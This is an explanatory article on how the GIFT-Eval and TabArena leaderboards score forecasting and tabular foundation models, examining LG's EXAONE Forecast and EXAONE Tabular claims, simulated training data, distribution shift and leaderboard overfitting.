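Suppose there were only two settings, and a model's error was half the seasonal rule's in one (a ratio of 0.5) and 20% higher in the other (1.2). Its score would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1.2} \approx 0.77$, so its typical error would be about 23% below the rule's. The ordinary average of the two ratios would be 0.85. With a geometric mean, the choice of baseline cannot change the order of the models, because a different baseline would multiply every model's score by the same factor. Chen and colleagues' system scored 0.656 for MASE and 0.449 for CRPS, which is averaged the same way.

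The second summary is the average rank. The leaderboard ranks all entries in each setting from lowest to highest error, then averages each entry's 97 ranks. Like Elo ratings, this ignores the size of the errors. The two summaries can order models differently. In 2024, TimesFM had a slightly lower CRPS than Moirai-large on the economics and finance settings (0.729 against 0.736), but Moirai-large had the better average rank (3.17 against 4.83).

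In 2024 Salesforce's default ranking used CRPS, as did *GIFT-Eval / src /utils.py*, a copy of the leaderboard's code stored in June 2025. Salesforce added a MASE ranking in August 2025, and by September the main table used it. Chen and colleagues also treat average MASE rank as the official measure in 2026. The model at the top of the default table therefore has the best record at predicting medians. The leaderboard still offers the CRPS ranking, which is more useful for planning for unusually high or low outcomes.

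### Why average rank depends on the other entries

A model's rank in a setting is one plus the number of entries that beat it there. Its average rank $\bar{r}_i$ is therefore

$$\bar{r}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ji}$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the share of the 97 settings in which entry $j$ beats entry $i$. Every new entry that wins anywhere makes the average rank worse, even though the model and its forecasts are unchanged.

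A system's average rank can change when another system is added, so an average rank copied from the leaderboard in August is not comparable with one from October. Among 133 entries in September 2026, the leading system, STRIDE + Synapse, had an average rank of 15.124. When Chen and colleagues added their own system, that average increased to 15.412. The increase of 0.288, about 28/97, means the new system must have beaten STRIDE + Synapse in the equivalent of 28 of the 97 settings. The same addition moved LG's EXAONE Forecast Agent from 19.495 to 19.928, which means the new system beat it in the equivalent of 42 settings.

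New entries can also reverse the order of two older ones. In this invented case with three settings, A is ahead of B until a developer submits two versions of another model, C1 and C2:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

C1 and C2 lose to both older models in the first two settings but beat A in the third. A still beats B in two of the three settings, yet B now ranks higher. Families of similar models are common on the real leaderboard, which lists five sizes of Toto 2.0, a model from the software company Datadog. A model that does well against Toto gets credit five times. The geometric mean avoids this problem because it compares each model only with the seasonal rule.

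STRIDE + Synapse leads with an average rank of 15.4, which means that it beat the average opponent in 89% of settings. With so many entries, a system can rank highly overall without being the best in any setting. Chen and colleagues' system was third overall, although its best place in any single setting was third and its worst was 82nd, on daily air-quality data. A company that needs one kind of forecast would learn more from the results for the most similar settings than from the overall ranking.

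GIFT-Eval's published calculation does not include confidence intervals, unlike TabArena's. The 97 settings also overlap heavily because many cover the same series at different forecast lengths or frequencies, so they provide less evidence than 97 unrelated datasets would.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A foundation model for forecasting learns from billions of past values, many from public sources. If those values include the test period of a GIFT-Eval dataset, the model may have partly memorized the answers. Aksu and colleagues found some overlap between the benchmark and the training data of each of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai.

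The GIFT-Eval team therefore published a separate training collection of 88 datasets, with 4.5 million time series and about 230 billion values, none of which appear in the tests. They also trained new versions of Moirai on it to show that it works. Model developers do not have to use this collection, but if they train on other data, they have to check for overlap with the tests themselves.

Since August 2025, each entry has carried a flag for test-data leakage. Under Salesforce AI Research's instructions for submitters, *GIFT-EVAL*, a developer must answer "yes" if the training data overlapped with the test portion of any dataset. Chronos-small, for example, is marked "yes". Training on the earlier 90%, which Salesforce provides for that purpose, does not count as leakage. In the September 2025 code, the main table places all entries marked "no" above those marked "yes", regardless of accuracy.

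### Six categories

Developers also assign each entry to one of six categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Statistical | Traditional methods that calculate a forecast from a series' own past |
| Deep learning | Neural networks trained from scratch |
| Pretrained | Foundation models trained once and applied unchanged to every dataset |
| Fine-tuned | Foundation models with further training on each dataset |
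| Zero-shot | Pretrained models that used neither the test data nor the training portion of any GIFT-Eval dataset |
| Agentic | Systems that work in several steps, with agents or a language model producing the forecasts, choosing among them or reasoning about them |

Salesforce added the zero-shot category in August 2025 because a model that has trained on the first 90% of a dataset has an advantage over one that has not. The zero-shot condition is stricter than the leakage flag. For instance, Chen and colleagues used 300,000 windows from GIFT-Eval's training portion, which is not leakage under the rules but disqualifies a model from the zero-shot category.

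Users can filter the table by category, but this only hides the other entries, because the code has already calculated the average ranks. The order within the zero-shot category therefore still depends on results against agentic, fine-tuned and statistical entries, and against models with leaked test data.

### What does "agentic" mean here?

The agentic label on GIFT-Eval describes how a system produces its forecasts. Agentic entries make the same forecasts in the same 97 settings as all the others, and the leaderboard scores them the same way. The Asia Business Daily is wrong to describe the category as a measure of how well AI can automate work. NewsTomato's description, AI that analyses data and makes forecasts by itself, is much closer.

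Chen and colleagues' system shows what a language model can contribute, although they do not call it agentic. It collects forecasts from 13 existing models and combines them, and a language model then adjusts the result. They measured the average rank at several stages:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Eight models with equal weights | 31.4 |
| The same eight, with weights chosen for each series by boosted trees | 22.6 |
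| Blended with Datadog's combination of ten models | 20.7 |
| Adjusted by the language model | 20.0 |

Most of the improvement came from combining the models well, and the language model's adjustment added little. The researchers caution that accuracy can improve a lot even when rank improves only slightly.

Some developers use the word "agentic" even more loosely. Racine.ai's *RacineCast-1* (2026) presents an "agentic" system that is a weighted average of public models' forecasts, with 55% from Datadog's combination, 20% each from Toto 2.0 and TiRex-2, and 5% from Chronos-2. The weights are the same for every series, and no language model or agent chooses them. The system is hard to call agentic by Salesforce's definition. High places in this category may therefore reflect skilful averaging more than an ability to plan or act.

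### Does Salesforce rerun the tests?

Developers download the GIFT-Eval data, run their own models and submit two files, one with the results and the other with the model's name, category, leakage flag and other details. Salesforce's instructions do not mention any rerun of the tests, whereas TabArena's maintainers rerun a sample when a developer asks for verification.

Since October 2025 the leaderboard has shown which entries have published the code needed to reproduce their results. Outsiders can check those entries, but publishing the code is optional, and the code alone cannot confirm the leakage flag, which depends on what the model was trained on. Developers who combine existing models often have to trust other people's flags. For example, Chen and colleagues checked their own training data for overlap, but they also cite the leaderboard's "no" flags for the 13 models inside their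 system.

The test answers are also public, so developers can test many versions of a model and submit the one that happens to score highest, as on TabArena. To guard against this, Racine.ai publicly recorded its weights before running any test. GIFT-Eval does not require other developers to do so.

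## What is known about EXAONE Forecast and its first place?

LG says that EXAONE Forecast ranked first among zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval in August 2026, but the company has published too little for outsiders to tell how the model works or by what margin it won. The evidence is better for a separate system, the EXAONE Forecast Agent, which ranked second on the whole leaderboard in September, although its rivals' scores were so close that the exact rank means little.

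### What has LG disclosed?

LG AI Research published a model card, code and weights for EXAONE Tabular. It appears to have published none of these for EXAONE Forecast, and no technical report either, so the model's size, design and training datasets are unknown.

According to the August announcement, LG trained the model on both real and simulated series. 이 gives the amount of simulated data as "2조 개", or two trillion items, which could mean whole series or single values. The Asia Business Daily reported it as two trillion simulated series and did not mention the real data.

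The two trillion figure is much more likely to refer to single values than to whole series. *$t_0$* (2026) presents t0-alpha, a forecasting model trained on about 540 billion values. Two trillion values would be about four times as many, which is plausible for a company of LG's size, but two trillion series of only 100 values each would be about 370 times as many.

The real data may not be LG's own. 이 lists its fields as the internet, sales, energy, economics, healthcare and transport, which are six of GIFT-Eval's seven domains. LG may therefore have used the public training collection that Salesforce released with the benchmark, as t0-alpha's developers did. This is only a guess, but if it is right, every competitor had access to the same real data.

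### By how much did it win?

The press reports give no MASE, CRPS or average rank for EXAONE Forecast, and they don't name the runner-up. They also disagree about which category LG beat Google and Alibaba in. NewsTomato and The Investor say zero-shot, while 이 says agentic. None of them names the rival models. Google's zero-shot model was probably a version of TimesFM, its main forecasting family, but the reports don't indicate which model Alibaba used.

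Other models' scores at least show how strong EXAONE Forecast's competition was. The scores come from a September comparison of released models in *$t_0$*. EXAONE Forecast is not included, which is consistent with LG not having released it. A score of 1 means a model performed as well as the seasonal naive rule, and lower is better.

| Model | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 (Google) | 0.667 | 0.456 |
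| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B (Datadog) | 0.696 | 0.476 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.697 | 0.478 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.698 | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (Google) | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| TiRex | 0.716 | 0.489 |

If LG's Google rival was TimesFM-2.5, a MASE of about 0.70 would probably have beaten it. Beating TimesFM-3.0 would have taken about 0.66, which is a much stronger result.

The comparison calls all these models zero-shot, but GIFT-Eval's category of that name is narrower. *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) lists the categories that developers declared for several entries. TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were declared "zero-shot" and had average ranks of 53.5 and 58.4. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had better average ranks, 47.2 and 44.2, but were declared "pretrained". A model could therefore come first in the zero-shot category while ranking below other foundation models that forecast without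 further training. EXAONE Forecast's place also depends on which category Google chose for TimesFM-3.

### RacineCast-1, first overall in July

A month before LG's announcement, Racine.ai reported that its system was first on the whole leaderboard. It had added its own results to the board of 7 July and ranked first by both MASE and CRPS. The system averages four public forecasts with fixed weights. According to its model card, *RacineCast-1*, it does this separately at each quantile level. If the median forecasts of Datadog's combination, Toto 2.0, TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 for next month's air conditioner sales were 100, 110, 90 and 120, RacineCast-1 would predict

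$$0.55 \times 100 + 0.20 \times 110 + 0.20 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 120 = 101$$

Chen and colleagues list the models in Datadog's combination, which already include Chronos-2 and the same version of Toto, so the blend contains eleven different models.

Racine.ai made this result unusually easy to check. It published its code, a script that recalculates the ranking, and the raw results of all 28 blends it considered. It also rebuilt Datadog's combination and matched the official results to within 0.0000005. It recorded the weights in advance, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards, but it then chose one of the 28 blends. If it chose by test score, a little of the lead may be luck. Anyone could estimate how much from the published results.

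The model card also calls the system "zero-shot". Racine.ai did no training of its own, but the leaderboard lists two of the blend's members as "pretrained", so the blend would probably not qualify for Salesforce's zero-shot category. A model can therefore rank first in that category without outperforming blends like this one.

RacineCast-1's own lead was brief. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) reconstructed the leaderboard's history in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* and found that RacineCast-1 had dropped to eighth by 7 August, the day of LG's announcement.

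### What does the EXAONE Forecast Agent add?

LG has not explained what the Agent does beyond EXAONE Forecast, and Thierry and Rochet found no public description of the Agent. Sikder and Pillutla describe all ten leading entries on 7 September, including the Agent, as systems that select or combine several forecasters for each series. Nine of the ten have no declared code for reproducing their results. The Agent's errors in the 97 settings are public, so outsiders can verify its rank but not how LG achieved it.

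The leader, STRIDE + Synapse, combines two published methods. STRIDE trains a small language model on written reasoning about time series and feeds its internal representations into a forecasting model. Synapse combines the forecasts of several foundation models and adjusts the weight given to each as it goes, based on how well each has been performing.

But a system can rank high without an agent or a language model. Thierry and Rochet's system, TW3Cast, uses a fixed table that assigns one or more forecasters to each setting. They filled in the table by testing candidates on the last part of each dataset's training portion. Many of the candidates were public models that they had trained further on those datasets. The best public model in their pool had an average rank of 33.8. The full system reached 19.4, almost the same as the Agent's 19.2 on that day.

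TW3Cast learned from the benchmark's own training data, so it is not a zero-shot system. The agentic category also allows systems to learn from that data, so the Agent's rank is not evidence of how well EXAONE Forecast predicts unfamiliar data.

In the official results of 23 September, the Agent was second to STRIDE + Synapse. These are the average ranks with Chen and colleagues' own system included:

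| Place | System | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE + Synapse | 15.412 |
| 2 | EXAONE Forecast Agent | 19.928 |
| 3 | Chen and colleagues' system | 19.990 |
| 4 | TW3Cast | 20.340 |
| 5 | LS-MoE | 20.412 |
| 15 | TimesFM-3 | 29.216 |

Less than half a rank separates second place from fifth. Even the gap between first and second may be due to chance. Sikder and Pillutla tested it on the results of 7 September, when it was 4.25 ranks. Because the 97 settings overlap, they treat the 28 datasets behind them as the separate pieces of evidence. The smallest true gap that such a test would detect 80% of the time is

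$$(t_{0.975} + t_{0.80}) \times \text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the gap, and the two $t$ values come from a standard statistical table and add up to about 3 here. With a standard error of 3.05, the gap would have to be about 9.3 ranks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 ranks in the Agent's favor to 10.9 in favor of STRIDE + Synapse.

The order also depends on the measure. The Agent was first and STRIDE + Synapse second by the geometric mean of MASE, which reflects the size of the errors. LG's system therefore has as good a claim to the lead as its rival, though 16 or 17 entries, depending on the test, were statistically indistinguishable by this measure.

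Google's TimesFM-3 was one of them, but the plain EXAONE Forecast was not, at least under that name. This hints that TimesFM-3 is now ahead of EXAONE Forecast. The hint is weak because, if the Agent uses EXAONE Forecast, the two will have similar strengths and weaknesses, and a test can then detect even a small gap between them.

By 13 November the leaderboard had 170 entries. In the ten weeks since the September test, the Agent and another system, limix_moe, had swapped places seven times solely because other developers had submitted entries.

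### Can a forecaster learn from simulated series alone?

Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) showed in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* that a model can learn to forecast real data from simulations alone. They trained several networks on about a billion series from a three-step simulator called SarSim0, and on no real series. LG used both real and simulated data, and its simulator may work differently.

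**1. Generate a basic series.** SarSim0 uses SARIMA, a traditional statistical model in which each value depends on earlier ones. Leaving out some of the noise terms, the formula is

$$y_t = \sum_i \phi_i\, y_{t-i} + \sum_j \Phi_j\, y_{t-js} + \epsilon_t$$

The weights $\phi_i$ apply to the most recent values, the weights $\Phi_j$ apply to values at the same point in earlier seasons of length $s$, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. Each simulated series uses only one of the two sets of weights because keeping a series stable with both is hard.

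Random weights often make the series explode. With a single weight of 1.1, for example, a shock grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. SarSim0 therefore draws numbers $p_i$ with an absolute size below 1 and calculates the weights from them:

$$1 - \sum_i \phi_i L^i = \prod_i (1 - p_i L)$$

where $L$ means "one step earlier". Drawing 0.9 and 0.5 gives $y_t = 1.4\,y_{t-1} - 0.45\,y_{t-2} + \epsilon_t$. The weight of 1.4 looks explosive, but the negative term pulls the series back and shocks fade. SarSim0 then adds up successive values to create trends.

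**2. Combine two rhythms.** Electricity use rises and falls every day, but the swings may be smaller at weekends. To imitate this, SarSim0 can multiply a fast series $b_t$ by a slow one $e_t$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$y_t = (1 + \omega\, e_t)\, b_t$$

The random number $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the slow rhythm affects the fast one. In other cases, SarSim0 adds the two rhythms.

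**3. Add irregular noise.** SarSim0 adds bursts and spikes that depend on the current level of the series. Some resemble spare-part sales, which can be zero for weeks and then jump.

The results on GIFT-Eval were good for the models of the time:

| Model | Training data | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | SarSim0 | 0.837 | 0.573 |
| PatchTST | Training portion of each test dataset | 0.848 | 0.587 |
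| PatchTST | KernelSynth, an older simulator | 0.977 | 0.702 |
| PatchTST | ForecastPFN, another older simulator | 1.346 | 1.060 |
| Chronos-Base | Real and simulated series | 0.870 | 0.647 |
| AutoARIMA | Fitted to each test series | 1.074 | 0.912 |

The same network did slightly better when trained on SarSim0 data than on real training data from the test datasets, and much better than when trained on data from the older simulators. In a shorter training run, removing the combined rhythms from SarSim0 raised the forecast error (CRPS) from 0.576 to 0.647, while removing the irregular noise raised it only to 0.594.

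The networks also beat AutoARIMA, which fits a SARIMA model to each series, even though SarSim0 is built on SARIMA. One likely reason is that AutoARIMA must estimate its weights from a single series, which may be short or noisy, while a trained network can use patterns from a billion others. Oreshkin and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. However, AutoARIMA had a lower MASE than PatchTST (0.843 against 0.877) on a separate collection of mostly business and economic series.

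Models trained only on simulated data have not matched the best models of 2026. TimesFM-3.0's MASE of 0.667 is about 20% lower than that of PatchTST trained with SarSim0. The two models also differ in network design, so the training data may not be the main cause of the gap.

LG says its mix of real and simulated data helps EXAONE Forecast cope with changes that have not occurred before. SarSim0 is weak at this, since the real series least like its simulations had sudden, lasting shifts in level or isolated spikes and outages, such as a factory might see when it loses a large customer or a machine fails. Developers can program such events into a simulator, as t0-alpha's developers did with level shifts, closures and spikes. LG has not said whether it did the same.

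## Do leaderboard ranks carry over to a company's own data?

TabArena is a fairly good guide to which table models a company should try first. But EXAONE Tabular's lead over boosted trees is far smaller on a broader set of tables, so TabArena is a poor guide to how much these models will improve on the trees. There is almost no evidence about how EXAONE Forecast performs outside GIFT-Eval.

TabArena's random splits draw training and test rows from the same source under the same conditions. Suppose a factory has inspection records for 20,000 battery cells, all made with one supplier's material. Good cells have a resistance of about 21 mΩ, and most cells above 30 mΩ fail. A random split puts cells from the same weeks and machines in both the training and test sets, so a model may score very well. Then the factory changes supplier, and good cells now measure 31 mΩ. A boosted tree and EXAONE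 Tabular would both reject many of them, because high resistance usually meant failure in the old records. A new machine setting could cause the same errors.

A random split is still right for some uses. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people with the same table of card payments. One looks for fraud among past payments, so a random sample of those payments is a fair test. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, so the test has to use payments made after the training period.

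### Later periods and new groups

Purucker and colleagues built a benchmark, BeyondArena, that includes both situations. They selected its 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates. According to *Seldon TFM family*, 103 use random splits. The other 39 use either a temporal split, in which the test rows come after the training rows, or a grouped split, which puts all rows from one hospital or customer in either the training set or the test set. A grouped split matches the situation of a factory opening a new production line.

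The researchers compared three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight older kinds of model. The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, while tuned older models did better on temporal, grouped and very large datasets. But these categories overlap. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers separated the effects, only size above 100,000 rows and grouped splits clearly hurt the foundation models. Predicting a later period did not by itself favor the older models.

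Foundation models clearly beat the best older model on half of the 142 datasets, matched it on another fifth, and clearly lost on the remaining 42. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so the finding that older models win on large and grouped data goes against their commercial interest. Part of the foundation models' weakness on grouped data may come from how the researchers prepared the tables, since TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially without that preparation.

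Using the wrong split can also change which model looks best. The researchers repeated the test on two grouped datasets with random splits. Compared with the rankings from the proper splits, about a quarter of the model pairs swapped places on one dataset and about a fifth on the other (Kendall's tau of 0.49 and 0.60).

EXAONE Tabular came out after the paper, but the public leaderboard now includes it. In the October copy of the leaderboard in *TabAbax*, it ranks ninth of 41 entries overall. The next table shows the win rates that the Elo formula predicts from its leads over tuned and ensembled boosted trees.

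| EXAONE Tabular against | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, classification | 89% | 61% |
| LightGBM, classification | 88% | 64% |
| CatBoost, regression | 91% | 59% |
| LightGBM, regression | 91% | 61% |

EXAONE Tabular still beats the trees more often than not, but a company should expect a tree to do better on many tables. The trees were also at a disadvantage on BeyondArena because the researchers tried only 25 settings for each, compared with 200 on TabArena. In regression, RealMLP, a neural network that was tuned and ensembled, ranks above LG's model, with 1,274 points to 1,248.

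These ratings combine all the splits, so they do not show how much of the drop comes from changed conditions. BeyondArena also has more very large tables, where EXAONE Tabular can use only a sample of the support rows. Eo reports LG's results on four benchmarks but no separate test under changed conditions.

### How much accuracy does a new population cost?

A more direct test came in July 2026. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, gave nine foundation models support rows from one population and tested them on both that population and a different one. They used three datasets:

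- **Childhood lead:** predicting which children have high levels of lead in their blood, with households at different poverty levels in the two populations.
- **Home equity loans:** predicting who will repay, when the share of people who repay changes.
- **Voting:** predicting who will vote in the southern United States from data on other regions.

The AUC was lower on the new population, with drops ranging from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for childhood lead. A drop of 0.060 means that if you pair a child with high lead with a child without, the model puts 6 more of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Models that did better on the familiar population generally did better on the new one too, which is a reason to trust leaderboard order more than leaderboard scores.

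Loza and colleagues tested TabFM but not EXAONE Tabular or boosted trees, so their results cannot show which kind of model's performance drops less. Some of the drop may also come from a population that is harder for any model to predict. They conclude that training on real tables does not protect a model against such changes, but their comparison cannot establish this because they count TabFM as trained on real data, when Google trained it only on artificial tables.

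AUC also misses one common kind of failure. Suppose 2% of the cells in the support rows are faulty, but the new supplier's rate is 10%. If faulty and good cells otherwise look the same as before, the correct odds for each cell are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.10/0.90}{0.02/0.98} \approx 5.4 \times \text{old odds}$$

A cell with a predicted risk of 20% would really have a risk of about 58%. The AUC would stay the same because the order of the cells wouldn't change, but a factory that scraps cells with a predicted risk above 50% would keep this one.

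With a foundation model, the factory can inspect a few hundred of the new cells, add them to the support rows and immediately get different predictions. A boosted tree must be retrained first, although this is usually quick with default settings. The old supplier's rows may still mislead either model, and *TabAbax* warns that outdated or mislabelled support rows can make predictions worse without any visible sign.

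### Breaking the models on purpose

Neuralk compared EXAONE Tabular with TabFM on artificial tables from a suite called "Breaking TFMs". The suite has 31 tables, grouped into ten tests. Each test starts from an easy control table and adds one difficulty. The score is how far the model's accuracy falls as a share of the best possible accuracy.

EXAONE Tabular tied for sixth of ten models. It did worst on the parity task, where it was no better than guessing. The task's eight yes-or-no columns have only 256 combinations, so 1,600 training rows contain about six examples of each. A simple lookup table that returned the most common label for each combination would come close to the best possible accuracy.

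A more practical weakness is handling columns with many categories, such as part numbers. With 1,000 equally common values, EXAONE Tabular lost 12.0% of its relative accuracy, while the best model, Seldon-Mini, lost 7.5%. Every model lost accuracy because each value appeared only about twice.

The missing-value test gave a better result. In its hardest version, one column was missing for every row in one class and present for every row in the other, so the gaps alone identified the class. EXAONE Tabular's performance did not measurably drop. The model can use gaps as a signal at least when the pattern is this obvious, even though its software fills them with the column's mean. It may receive a separate signal for missing values, or it may detect that hundreds of rows share exactly the same value. The test doesn't show whether it would detect a few informative gaps.

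Neuralk did not run boosted trees on these tables. Boosted trees would probably struggle with parity too, because they split the data on one column at a time and no single column helps predict parity.

### Why does training on artificial tables work at all?

The usual explanation, based on the Bayesian reasoning behind TabPFN, is that a model does well on a real table if the generator of its synthetic training tables could have produced a similar one. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how similar real and generated tables are. They reproduced or approximated the generators of four models and described each table with 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells, the class imbalance and the strength of the link between columns and labels.

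They then drew 1,024 tables from each generator and gave each table a neighbourhood extending to its fifth-nearest artificial neighbour. A real dataset counted as covered if it fell inside at least one neighbourhood. The best generator, TabICLv2's, covered 22 of TabArena's 38 classification datasets (57.9%). The approximation of TabSwift's generator covered none.

TabSwift nevertheless does far better than the default random forest on those datasets, so a model doesn't need coverage by this measure to make useful predictions. Models with better coverage did tend to be more accurate, but this trend came mostly from TabICLv2, which was best at both and also differs from the others in design and training. The researchers did not study LG's generator.

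Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against the Bayesian explanation in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained each model on a single real table. One, trained only on images of handwritten digits converted into rows of numbers, predicted California house prices well. Another, trained on a table of colleges, nearly matched a random forest across 107 unrelated datasets. Neither table resembles most of the data its model predicted well.

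The number of columns mattered much more than the number of rows, apparently because columns create tasks. Any column can serve as the label, and any subset of the others as the inputs, so a table with $k$ columns offers about

$$k \times 2^{k-1}$$

tasks, or 10 million for 20 columns. When the researchers allowed only five tasks from a table, the model was barely better than guessing. With tens of thousands, it predicted well.

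Shaheen and colleagues think the models learn a general skill of finding the support rows most like the query row and combining their labels. In the battery example, the model would predict that cell D will fail because it resembles C. Models that were better at finding matching rows were also more accurate, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. One of the researchers, Frank Hutter, also co-authored the original TabPFN paper.

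In their tests, training on tables from the same field gave no advantage. If that result holds, it matters little that LG trained its model without factory data. But the support rows matter a great deal, and a model cannot find useful matches for a new supplier's cells if all its examples come from the old supplier.

### Gaps in the artificial tables

Developers often deliberately leave the hardest problems out of artificial training data. Neuralk and Bairong both discard artificial tables whose labels can't be predicted from the columns, because a model can learn little from them. *TabAbax* acknowledges that this may weaken a model on real data with faint signals and a lot of noise, such as a bank's data for predicting which of its reliable customers will miss a payment.

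A typical generator of artificial tables also uses one causal graph for a whole table, so the same rules apply to every row. In a factory, those rules change over time as machines wear and suppliers change. Neuralk says that its Seldon models do not represent time or groups. On BeyondArena, Seldon ranks second on the random-split datasets but fourth when the leaderboard includes the temporal and grouped ones. Eo describes missing values and noise in LG's artificial tables but does not mention rules that change over time.

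The 57.9% coverage figure could not reveal such gaps, because the 21 numbers do not capture changes over time, label errors or the meaning of the columns.

### Stock returns and factory sensors

Forecasting models face a different problem when a series is almost unpredictable. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos on the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks. The forecasts were nearly flat and poor at ranking the stocks from best to worst. The problem largely disappeared when the models predicted trading volume for the same stocks.

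Flat forecasts are partly a correct response to noise. If $R^2$ is the share of variation that anyone could predict, the swings in a well-scaled forecast can be at most

$$\sqrt{R^2}$$

times as large as the real swings. Simple methods explained only 0.44% of the variation in stock returns, which gives about 7%. Across the 97 GIFT-Eval settings, the median was 56%, which gives 75%. TimesFM and Chronos behaved much as the formula suggests. On the 65 more predictable settings, their forecasts kept about three quarters of the real swings, and on the six least predictable, less than 6%. GIFT-Eval consists mostly of series that are far easier to predict than stock returns, so a high rank there is little help to a trader.

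The poor ranking has a separate cause. Suppose stock A rises by 2% and stock B by 1%. One model predicts 1% for A and 0% for B. Another predicts 1% for A and 2% for B. Both models are wrong by one percentage point on each stock, so error measures such as MASE give them the same score, but only the first would lead an investor to buy the better stock.

Wan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding correct ranking during training. In a small test model, the correlation between predicted and actual returns across stocks rose from 0.046 to 0.126. That is still weak, although in finance even a correlation of 0.05, which corresponds to predicting the direction correctly 51.6% of the time, can be valuable. The researchers did not test EXAONE Forecast, but its GIFT-Eval rank is no reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

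Leaderboard ranks seem to carry over better to industrial data. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at the software company Cognite, has 187 forecasting tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport. Its measurements are more frequent than GIFT-Eval's, and more of its tasks involve several related series. Of the three models compared, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error overall and on seven of the nine data sources. It also ranks above the other two, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, on GIFT-Eval. The GIFT-Eval ranking therefore carried over for these models overall, but a company whose data resembled one of the two remaining sources would have chosen the wrong model by following it.

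*Timestral* (2026), which presents a new forecasting model, extends the comparison to more models and ranks the largest version of its own model first, with a MASE 35% below that of the seasonal naive rule. The comparison includes only models with public weights, so it excludes EXAONE Forecast.

Haugland and colleagues also adjusted a simulator to imitate one industrial field and trained a model on its output. The model's errors fell in that field but rose on GIFT-Eval. Training on an equal mix of general and specialised simulations gave the lowest errors in the industrial case study and reversed most of the increase on GIFT-Eval. A developer who judged models only by GIFT-Eval might have rejected the specialised simulations, even though they reduced errors on the industrial data.

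### Can developers overfit to a leaderboard?

Developers can overfit to a leaderboard without training on any of its test data, by scoring several versions of a model on that data and submitting the best one. The more versions they try, the more luck inflates the best score. If all versions are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of five scores will be about $1.2\sigma$ too high on average, and the best of 100 about $2.5\sigma$ too high.

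Ning and colleagues found that choosing among five versions of TabPFN-3 added 4 Elo points through luck, which implies a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of 3 to 4 points. The best of 100 similar versions would then score about 9 points too high, nearly as much as LG's 11-point lead over Google. Versions that differed more could produce a larger effect. Selection can therefore easily produce leads of this size, though this does not show that LG gained its lead this way.

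Results on other benchmarks offer only a little evidence of overfitting. LimiX-2 was second on TabArena in October but seventh on BeyondArena. Its errors on BeyondArena were still the third closest to those of the best model on each dataset, so it may simply do badly on certain kinds of table. Kumo-Tabular was first on both leaderboards, and EXAONE Tabular was tenth on one and ninth on the other. If most developers had tuned heavily to TabArena's tables, the order would probably have changed more.

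Other foundation models' lead over boosted trees shrank too. TabICLv2 leads LightGBM in classification by 159 points on TabArena but by 33 on BeyondArena, probably because TabArena mostly contains the kinds of table that suit foundation models. Purucker and colleagues criticise the whole field for relying on such benchmarks. A developer could follow every rule and still build a model better suited to the leaderboard's data than to a factory's.

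Testing on several benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because the benchmarks share datasets. Zhao and colleagues found 26 of TabArena's 51 datasets in TALENT, one of the larger collections that LG used. BeyondArena also reuses some TabArena datasets.

Private benchmarks stop outsiders from tuning to the test, but their owners often compete with the developers whose models they test. Neuralk's Seldon won 35% to 38% of its comparisons with Kumo-Tabular on TabArena and BeyondArena, but 54% on Neuralk's own TabBench. Neuralk says it did not tune its models on any benchmark, and TabBench's different datasets and measure of error could explain the gap. A company can avoid both problems by testing models on its own unpublished records, which no developer has seen.

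### A test on a company's own records

A battery maker with a year of inspection records and LG's permission for commercial use could compare EXAONE Tabular with a boosted tree on those records in a few days.

1. **Set aside the last three months.** Use the first nine months as support rows for EXAONE Tabular and as training data for the tree. Remove any column that the factory would not yet know at the time of prediction, such as the result of a later repair.
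2. **Tune the tree fairly.** Try at least 25 settings of CatBoost or LightGBM, choosing among them by their results on months eight and nine. Include the default settings and the factory's current method as well.
3. **Fix every choice, then use the last three months once.** Trying several versions on them would repeat the leaderboard problem.
4. **Count the cost of mistakes.** A missed fault usually costs far more than a false alarm.
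5. **Measure the delay in real use.** TabArena's times come from predicting many rows together. If cells arrive one at a time, EXAONE Tabular's standard software has to process all the support rows for each one, while a tree can answer almost immediately.

With invented figures of $500 for a missed fault and $10 for a false alarm, the result might look like this:

| Over three months | Missed faults | False alarms | Cost of mistakes |
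|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned boosted tree | 40 | 900 | $29,000 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 34 | 1,050 | $27,500 |

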